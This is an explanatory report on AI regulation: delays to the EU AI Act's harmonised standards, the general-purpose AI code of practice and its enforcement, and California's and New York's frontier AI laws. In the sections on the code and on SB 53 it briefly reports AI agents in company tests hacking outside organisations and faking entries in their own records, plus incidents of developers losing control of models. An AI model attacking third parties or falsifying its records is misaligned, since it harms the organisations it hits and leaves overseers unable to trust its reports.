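A published standard takes legal effect only after the European Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal. As the Commission told the European Ombudsman, the European Parliament or a member state can still object after that, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

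Under the Commission's demanding checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, partly to catch problems before a draft is finished. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found faults in how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

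Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, has completed every stage. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* dates the original request to 22 May 2023. The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to the AI governance company Lumenova AI (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the standard was approved in June, and it was published in July. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

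### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

The Commission's first deadline for the standards was April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC warned of significant delays, and they later missed the deadline. On 23 June 2025 the Commission issued a revised request with a new deadline of 31 August. It allowed up to two months for an updated work plan, so the plan could be due only about a week before the standards. CEN and CENELEC missed the 31 August deadline too.

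In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on a measure to speed up the standards, which *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote, publish the text, and leave the comments for the next version. They aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. That October, the European Parliament's briefing listed all but EN 18286 as still under development.

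Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start to the availability of standards or other compliance tools. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), once the Commission confirmed that the tools were available, companies would have six months to prepare for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 12 months for AI inside products such as medical devices. The duties would start by 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and by 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, even if the tools were still unavailable.

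Parliament and the Council dropped the link and turned those two backstops into fixed dates. The Parliament's briefing dates this change to 29 May 2026, but the official EU text records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signature on 8 July. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were originally due to begin. It cites late standards as a reason for the delay, but also member states' slowness in setting up their authorities and assessment systems, so JTC 21 is not solely responsible.

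For some systems the delay is permanent, because the high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they start unless its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit in time exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption may not last long for generative products, because companies often replace the underlying model, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

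EN 18286 took 349 days to get from the start of its public enquiry to its citation, which gives a rough idea of how long the remaining standards might take. At that pace, a draft would have to enter its enquiry by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the hiring rules start. Skipping the formal vote might save up to four months. But companies also need time to apply a standard. If they need the six months that the Commission first proposed, the enquiry should have opened by mid-June 2026.

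One case is weak evidence for a forecast, and the next standards may move faster now that everyone involved has been through the process once. But a draft that reaches its enquiry well into 2027 will probably come too late for sellers of hiring software to use before their duties begin. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so it will probably need an extension.

### Why the work took so long

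JTC 21 started work before the AI Act was final. The 2023 request was based on the Commission's proposal, and the Act entered into force only in August 2024, about eight months before the first deadline. The revised request kept the same ten subjects but adapted the detailed requirements to the final text. Starting before the law was settled largely explains why the committee missed the April 2025 deadline, but it is a weaker excuse for a delay until the end of 2026, more than two years after the final wording appeared.

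The committee also could not simply adopt existing international standards. The European Commission ruled that the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 did not satisfy the Act's article on quality management. It found basic differences in the purpose of the two management systems and in how they define "risk". The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO's management standards generally define it as the effect of uncertainty, which can include uncertainty about a company's own goals.

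The need for consensus also slows the work. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and says its members often struggled to agree. The consumer group ANEC (2025), which takes part in the drafting, accepts that the subject is technically complex, but also blames inefficient management, poor understanding of how to draft standards, and "obfuscation".

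Smith also points to the limited resources of the standards bodies. Expertise seems to have been scarce, since the rescue plan of October 2025 relied on people already doing the work. More staff might have helped, but European standards without AI's difficulties have also been late. The revision of a cement standard, for example, has been under way for more than a decade.

More time and staff would not have solved the lack of agreed thresholds. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) foresaw this problem in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, published by the Carnegie Endowment more than a year before the first deadline. In ordinary product safety, a manufacturer rates how severe and how likely each possible harm is, then uses a grid to check whether the combination is acceptable. This works tolerably well for injuries, which range from temporary discomfort to death. The AI Act also covers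 harm to fundamental rights, of which the EU's charter lists fifty, and no accepted scale exists for comparing an invasion of privacy with an unfair rejection from a job.

According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the standard setters were reluctant to set acceptable levels of such harm because they felt they lacked the expertise and the authority. Two of their critics, ANEC and the campaign group European Digital Rights, agreed that these decisions should be made through the democratic process, but the legislators had not set the levels either.

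Pouget and Zuhdi give an example of a numerical limit. The Commission could decide that a consistent 20% difference in scores between protected groups would trigger an investigation of a job-evaluation system. A system that gave men an average score of 70 and women 56 would reach that limit. The limit might be much lower for access to medical services. The Commission has already written rules this specific for tests that diagnose HIV or the COVID-19 virus, which state how many experiments to run, who should administer the test, what to measure, and which result is good enough.

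Later events fit the forecast. When the Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, the level of detail was one of its main complaints. The first standard to reach the Official Journal covers how a company organises itself, so its drafters could write it without specifying how much discrimination is tolerable. This supports the forecast but doesn't prove it, because many industries already had quality management systems, which may also explain why this standard came first. Lumenova AI notes that companies can extend their existing systems to meet EN 18286.

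The 2025 request made the problem harder to avoid by asking for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, and for standards that reflect accepted good practice rather than experimental research. The committee can hardly provide both where practitioners have not yet agreed on good practice.

### The dispute over stopping the clock

National leaders had called in October 2025 for ambitious simplification of digital rules. Most industry groups wanted more time but disagreed about how the delay should work. The table combines ANEC's submission with positions that Niestadt summarises.

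| Group | Position on the high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Connect Europe and GSMA, for telecoms companies | Start one year after the standards are in place |
| SME United, for small businesses | Start only when standards and official guidance are available |
| CCIA Europe, for technology companies | Postpone to fixed dates |
| ANEC, for consumers in standardisation | Keep the original dates |
| BEUC, for consumer organisations | Concern about the delay |
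| Trade unions and civil society groups | Do not reopen the Act at all |

The final law adopted the dates that CCIA Europe had asked for. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It considered the amendments technical, so it did not carry out a separate impact assessment.

Missing standards hurt some companies more than others. Makers of certain products may legally assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements. Without these, they need an outside assessor. Smith recalls that makers of radio equipment faced the same problem with cybersecurity rules, and nearly all had to plan for expensive outside assessment until the standards arrived in 2025.

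Among the uses that the Act lists, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Sellers of hiring or credit software assess their own systems whether or not a standard exists. Without one, the work would be harder and the outcome less certain, but the case for waiting for a standard is weaker for these sellers than for product manufacturers. Even so, the amendment delayed the rules for the listed uses by 16 months and those for AI in products by 12.

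ANEC mainly argued that harmonised standards are voluntary, so their absence should not suspend a legal duty. Companies often work under rules whose standards are still being developed, and consumers already face the risks. The amendment itself gives this argument some support. It bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment became law, although no harmonised standard specifies which safeguards are adequate. The recitals give examples, such as refusal training and output filters, and refer to the state of the art.

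The legislators evidently thought that providers of image generators could comply with that ban without a standard. The comparison is limited, because the ban concerns a few kinds of output, while a provider of hiring software must meet many requirements at once. But it is some evidence against the idea that no company can comply until the standards are finished.

Faster drafting also has drawbacks. Under the October 2025 measures, a trade union or small company could raise a serious objection during the public enquiry and still see the standard published unchanged. If the Commission then cited the standard, products could gain a presumption of conformity from a text with a known fault, at least until the next version. CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that working groups see each draft beforehand. But comments carry less weight when the committee doesn't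 have to resolve them before publication. EN 18286 did go through a formal vote.

It is also unclear who does the drafting. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory examined 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society, according to *Big Tech's Influence on EU AI Standards Raises Concerns*. In JTC 21's own March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half. The difference may depend on whether self-employed consultants count as independent. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and its code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations.

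Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman and asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The European Commission objected that its conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason to include them, but not to keep their affiliations secret. Influence also cannot be judged by numbers alone, since Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group that produced EN 18286.

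### Guidelines in place of standards

The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to write common specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It might instead issue guidance to fill the gap. The amended Act calls for guidelines on how to apply the high-risk requirements, but sets no new deadline for them. It does set deadlines for two narrower documents: guidelines on overlaps with product law by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring products after their release by 2 September 2027, three months before the hiring rules start.

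Officials can write guidelines without waiting for a committee to agree, though guidelines that only restated the Act would help very little. Officials could also take up Pouget and Zuhdi's suggestion and set out, with the help of civil society, what level of risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, a judgement that JTC 21 felt unable to make.

Even good guidelines could not fully replace harmonised standards, because they create no presumption of conformity. They would be most useful to a seller of hiring software, which assesses its own product anyway and mainly needs to know what the authorities expect. A manufacturer that wants to avoid an outside assessor would still need harmonised standards or common specifications.

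### Whether delay pays

Under the Commission's original proposal, companies could have benefited from late standards. The duties for hiring software would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that the tools were ready, and in December 2027 at the latest. Confirmation in January 2027 would have meant a July start, and confirmation in April would have meant an October start. Each month of delay until June would have given companies another month without the duties. Some of those companies could also have had experts on the committee, but they would not have fully controlled the timing because the Commission could have relied on other tools, such as its own guidance.

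There is little evidence that anyone stalled on purpose. ANEC's complaint about obfuscation comes closest, but its submission gives no examples. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines before the Commission proposed the postponement, when late standards could have left companies with legal duties and no agreed way to meet them. Businesses do not always welcome delay. The cement industry, for example, is frustrated that its own standard is late. Large companies with their own lawyers and test engineers can manage without a standard and may prefer a later start, but small companies lose more from the uncertainty.

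With fixed dates, companies don't gain a month's delay in their duties for each month the standards are late. They may still hope for another postponement, particularly since the EU granted one in the last week before the duties were due to begin. The exemption for older systems makes another delay more attractive, because each delay would let more products onto the market under the old rules.

A credible threat of common specifications would instead encourage committee members to finish sooner, because those who wanted to influence the technical rules would have to finish before the Commission wrote its own. The Act already treats a missed deadline as one ground for the Commission to do so, but the Commission weakened the threat when it said it had no plans to use this power.

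## The EU code of practice for the most advanced models

Sellers of high-risk AI in the EU are still waiting for most of their standards. As of October 2026, the European Commission had not asked CEN and CENELEC to write any for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that build these models have had legal duties since August 2025, and most of the leading ones rely on a voluntary code of practice to meet them. This code is separate from the one on marking AI-generated content.

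### Article 55 and the computing threshold

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of control over AI.

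The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

so a model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

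A provider can work out the number of operations before training begins, which makes the threshold easy to apply. But that number is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and more companies cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. The experts who led drafting of the code assumed that only five to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, take capabilities into account, or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Otherwise, rules designed for a few rich laboratories will also bind companies whose models are well behind the leaders.

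### From a list of risks to an incident report

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet Article 55. Its Safety and Security chapter appeared in July 2025 alongside chapters on transparency and copyright, which concern general-purpose models more widely. According to the code, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

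A signatory starts by writing a safety framework, a policy that says which capabilities trigger which safeguards. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the framework at least once a year. For each model, it then works through these steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The provider lists the large-scale harms the model could cause, including several that the code makes compulsory, and writes scenarios for each.
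2. **Analyse them.** It tests the model, partly through open-ended exploration that might reveal unexpected behaviour, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be as rough as "moderate" or as precise as a range of probabilities and costs in euros.
3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** It compares the results with its own criteria. It must leave a safety margin, in case the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do or attackers get round the safeguards.
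4. **Apply safeguards.** If a risk is not acceptable, the provider holds back or restricts the model, adds safeguards, and goes through the earlier steps again.
5. **Report to the AI Office.** By the time the model goes on the market, the provider normally submits a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would overturn that conclusion. The report includes the test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant test.
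6. **Monitor the model in use.** The provider gives independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.
7. **Report serious incidents.** The deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due after the provider learns of the model's involvement |
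|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

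The attack on Hugging Face is a test of this timetable. OpenAI discovered its agents' activity on 19 July 2026, so if the attack counted as a serious incident, a first report would have been due by about 24 July. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI may still have met the deadline, because it made the attack public within the following week and the post may have come inside the five days. But the complaint suggests that the reporting system was not the AI Office's main source of news about the most serious incident so far.

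### Who decides what is acceptable

The code requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art" and safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks or hostile fine-tuning. METR (2025) reads the requirement for a state-of-the-art framework as an obligation to meet and exceed best practice. This goes beyond the term's usual legal meaning, which is the best generally acknowledged practice. A company may also find it hard to know what counts as state of the art, since it sees only its own methods and what its rivals publish. The AI Office can judge this better because it receives reports from every signatory.

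The code does not specify how robust safeguards must be to count as sufficiently robust. A UK AISI expert needed seven hours to break one system's biology safeguards, which might be plenty or far too little, depending on who is likely to attack and what they could do with the answers.

The provider also chooses the threshold for acceptable risk. In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the code, Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can currently do. The provider must justify how it uses the tiers, but it decides where each one begins.

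Suppose two companies test their models on the same 100 hacking tasks. One requires its strongest safeguards when a model solves 50, and the other when a model solves 80. A model that solves 60 would need the strongest safeguards at the first company but not at the second, and both companies could be following the code.

This is still better than letting a company set the line after seeing the results. Because the framework sets out the tiers, the AI Office can see where the line was before a model reached it, and can object if the company later moves it. To object to the line itself, the AI Office would have to show that the company's justification is poor. METR thought the rating in Anthropic's risk report was right but inadequately supported. A regulator that agreed would have to decide whether the inadequate support is a breach.

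### Principles first, exact rules later

The mixture of firm deadlines and flexible thresholds follows a pattern that *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended a year earlier. A principle states an aim, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule prescribes conduct, such as testing for dangerous capabilities by a particular protocol. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which conduct would serve its aim, but they leave companies less certain and cost more to enforce.

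Most requirements lie somewhere between rules and principles, and the best position can differ from one requirement to the next. The code's incident deadlines are rules, because compliance is easy to check. There is little reason to leave them vague, since companies can report on time without solving a scientific problem. The code's demand that risk be acceptable is close to a pure principle.

For the most advanced AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how companies apply them, and urgently building up the regulators' capacity. They expect rules to become more common over time. Their case depends on seven assumptions:

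- the risks are poorly understood and change quickly;
- many safety practices are still immature;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules;
- developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

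Anyone who rejects some of these, they add, may prefer more rules.

The events of 2026 support the assumption that risks change. A detailed rule written in 2024 would probably have focused on chatbots that give dangerous answers and done little to prevent agents from attacking other companies during a test.

The assumption that practices are immature is weaker than it was, since FAR.AI's results suggest that developers could already meet a requirement that models on their own computers resist common jailbreaks. The assumption still holds for misalignment, because requiring developers to rule it out would not be feasible.

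If companies profit from a generous reading of "acceptable", supervision is essential, because a principle restrains them only when somebody with enough knowledge can challenge that reading. A government that adopted the principles but neglected supervision would mostly be relying on companies to judge their own compliance.

### Filling the gaps by interpretation

Between the broad wording and a future standard, the AI Office and its advisers have begun to explain what parts of the code mean. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from 28 October, deals with Commitment 8, on who at a provider is responsible for systemic risk. The commitment distinguishes four jobs:

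- a board committee or independent body oversees how the company manages risk;
- executives such as the head of research own the risks that their work creates;
- another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and checks that work without running research or products;
- an internal auditor, or someone in a similar role, assures the board that the arrangements are adequate.

The code provides these examples and presumes that a company following them as appropriate has met the requirement. The company still has to decide, for instance, whether its structure is different enough to need another arrangement. The study interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into priorities and a checklist. The study is not binding, but a company that ignored it would need a good explanation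 if something went wrong.

Before the attack on Hugging Face, the OpenAI leaders handling an outage did not know about warning signs that another team had already seen. A person made responsible for bringing such warnings together might still fail to act on them, but teams would have someone to report them to.

The AI Office also interprets the code through a taskforce of signatories, which it set up in February 2026 and chairs. At the taskforce's meeting on 17 July, the Office explained how to use data on how a model is actually used in monitoring. It also discussed a more contentious matter, the clauses that Uuk calls "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a provider could consider deploying an unsafe model if its competitors had begun to do so. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, these clauses are in companies' safety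 frameworks.

Such a clause assumes that safeguards achieve little once a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's chatbot will explain to anyone how to attack a power station, a second company might argue that its own refusals now annoy honest engineers without stopping any attackers. This argument is not absurd, and the code applies similar reasoning to model theft by exempting providers from the security commitment for any model less capable than one anyone can download.

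The argument is much weaker when the rival still controls its model. The AI Office might soon restrict that model, and some attackers will not find it or will lose access to it. If every company lowers its safeguards to match the weakest, the AI Office will have to deal with several dangerous models instead of one. The clause also fits poorly with the promise to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, because a competitor's recklessness doesn't make a company's own model less dangerous.

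The AI Office told the taskforce that companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedures. Companies therefore could not routinely cite competition as a reason. But the conditions do not specify what evidence would be enough, and a company under commercial pressure would be the first to judge that.

### Who signed and who refused

*GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter item from February, lists 29 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The French company Mistral AI also signed. If the drafters were right that the Article 55 duties would apply to only five to 15 companies, many of the 29 do not yet need the Safety and Security chapter.

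Meta is the best-known company that refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI, which develops Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and complained that other parts would harm innovation.

Meta has a point about the level of detail, because Article 55 does not mention free access for outside evaluators or an executive in charge of checking risk. But refusing to sign does not remove any legal duty. If Meta's models pose systemic risk, it must still comply with Article 55 and show its compliance some other way. Uncertainty is also an odd reason to stay out, since a company outside the code has even less written guidance on what will satisfy the AI Office.

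The Commission has tried to make signing the code worthwhile. Its guidelines promise signatories more trust, while companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in greater detail (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year of the Article 55 duties, the Commission could not compel anyone to comply. It depended on companies to offer access to their models, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described its public pressure on Anthropic over Claude Mythos. Four powers took effect on 2 August 2026:

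- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code.
- Article 93 lets it order a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

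For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 3% fine would exceed €9 billion. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access. Before ordering measures, the Commission can negotiate with the provider and make its promises legally binding, much as it does in competition cases. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

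The AI Office has few staff for powers on this scale. Stan reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, and Agence Europe counted 40 of the office's 140 staff working on AI safety in June. The experts who led the drafting of the code had called for 100 people in the safety unit alone. Even with only five to 15 companies to supervise, the unit has two to seven people per company, and each company may update the report on its best model every six months.

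The AI Office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, and the panel can alert it to systemic risks. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which the code's drafters had recommended. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office.

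The AI Office began enforcement on 24 August by sending its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers whose models pose systemic risk also received questions on Article 55. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received requests, mostly companies that were not already talking to the AI Office informally. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports a similar explanation from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology.

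OpenAI and Anthropic had been in talks with the Commission since July. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin relies on Euronews for this and had not confirmed it independently. Virkkunen has described requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring without naming the recipients.

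In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could recall AI models "in extreme cases". No fine, restriction or recall had become public by early December, but four months is too short a time to conclude much from this. Christoph points out that under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the Commission opened cases against several large companies in the first year but fined none of them in that time.

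Access appears to be improving. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The new powers may have encouraged this, but it is hard to tell how much, because Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos before the powers took effect.

The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic will test the law as well as the companies. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers the tests. If they are right, OpenAI and Anthropic promised more than the Act requires, because the code covers a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release. But the AI Office's powers come from the Act, so it would have trouble fining a company for breaking a voluntary promise about conduct that the Act exempts.

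Even if the exemption does not apply, the Commission's strongest remedy, withdrawing or recalling a model, fits the OpenAI case badly because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. An order to contain and monitor internal tests better would be more useful, and it would require the AI Office to define adequate containment.

### Why there are no standards yet

The Act treats codes of practice as a stopgap until harmonised standards arrive. A standard would give providers of these models a presumption of conformity, which the code does not. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission nevertheless chose to see how the code performs before starting work on standards, and warns that companies could lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

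That date still looks realistic. Almost 41 months passed between the Commission's request for standards on high-risk AI and its citation of the quality management standard, EN 18286. At the same pace, a request in January 2027 would produce a usable standard around mid-2030. A standard for these models could well take longer, because its subject would be less familiar than quality management.

The best reason to wait before writing a standard is that a committee can only standardise what people already know how to do. When the code came out, its drafters gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples of the most advanced models. A standard based on the tests and safeguards of that time could have given a presumption of conformity to companies whose agents soon attacked real organisations. The Commission should also learn from reports under the code which methods work across several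 companies. A standard for these models would also need many of the same experts that JTC 21 is already short of for its late standards.

Companies can follow every step of the code and still learn afterwards that the AI Office disagrees with their judgement. Large developers can probably cope with this uncertainty, since they have lawyers, safety teams and regular contact with the regulator. It will matter more if the computing threshold starts to cover smaller companies.

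A public standard would also help outsiders, because researchers and customers could compare companies against the same requirements. Under the code, each company has its own tiers and sends its full report to the AI Office, while the public may see only a summary.

Waiting to request standards also keeps the Commission from using its main fallback, which is to write common specifications. It can do that only after the standards bodies have failed to satisfy a request.

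The code can change sooner. Its drafters proposed a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. On that schedule, the first review would be due in July 2027. The Commission could then turn the practices that have worked into firmer requirements, about three years before a standard is likely to exist.

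## American state laws and voluntary federal guidance

Under the EU's code of practice, companies choose their own risk tiers and the AI Office can object to them. California gives companies even more freedom over what they put in their safety frameworks, but the largest developers must publish one, and the state can penalise them for breaking it. New York will have much the same rules from January 2027. The federal government publishes voluntary guidance that companies may use in writing their frameworks.

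### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law was the first state statute specifically on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain systems, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the final law requires neither.

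The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains such a model only has to publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

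The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

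A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

- using national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
- setting thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
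- bringing in outside assessors;
- updating the framework;
- securing unreleased model weights;
- responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that the company carries all this out;
- managing the risks of its own internal use, including models that get round oversight.

The company has to describe its approach, but the approach does not have to be good. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company could comply even if it set its threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

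The first item on the list is how the framework relates to technical standards. A company need not adopt any, and for many dangers it could truthfully say there are none to adopt. The duty should become more useful as standards appear, because a company that ignores a good one will have to explain why or leave a noticeable omission in its framework.

California's law lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow that document, and does so, then counts as complying with California's reporting rules. This resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, but it covers only incident reporting.

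Companies must review their frameworks every year and may change them at any time, provided they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The text does not bar a company from raising a threshold the day before a release and publishing the justification three weeks later. With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

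Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

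The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified only as deception, if at all. It injured nobody, and there is no sign that it caused a billion dollars in damage. Some agents faked entries in their own records, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But lawyers could dispute whether the fake entries materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The law on catastrophic AI may therefore not have required a report of the attack, although it is the most serious incident so far.

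In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The EU can fine the largest companies many times more. California's penalty clause covers only large developers, so the state would need another law to fine a smaller one.

### New York's law and the federal challenge

New York lawmakers passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that they amend it. She signed the amended version, which is less strict than the original, on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking California's law, with a few important differences.

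The original version of New York's RAISE Act applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The final version covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. As in California, large developers must publish a framework and follow it.

The RAISE Act's original penalties were up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the new cap at $1 million per violation, although the governor's December announcement gave a figure of $3 million for repeat violations. In the same announcement, the governor promised to keep the original 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared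 with California's 15 days, and to create a state office to oversee developers.

As of December 2026, SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Federal politicians have tried to stop such laws. A proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years failed in July 2025, according to the California Attorney General's Office. In December 2025, the White House issued an executive order that sought to weaken state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

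A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Blocking one requires a court ruling or an act of Congress that overrides it, which lawyers call pre-emption. Neither is known to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act so far. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

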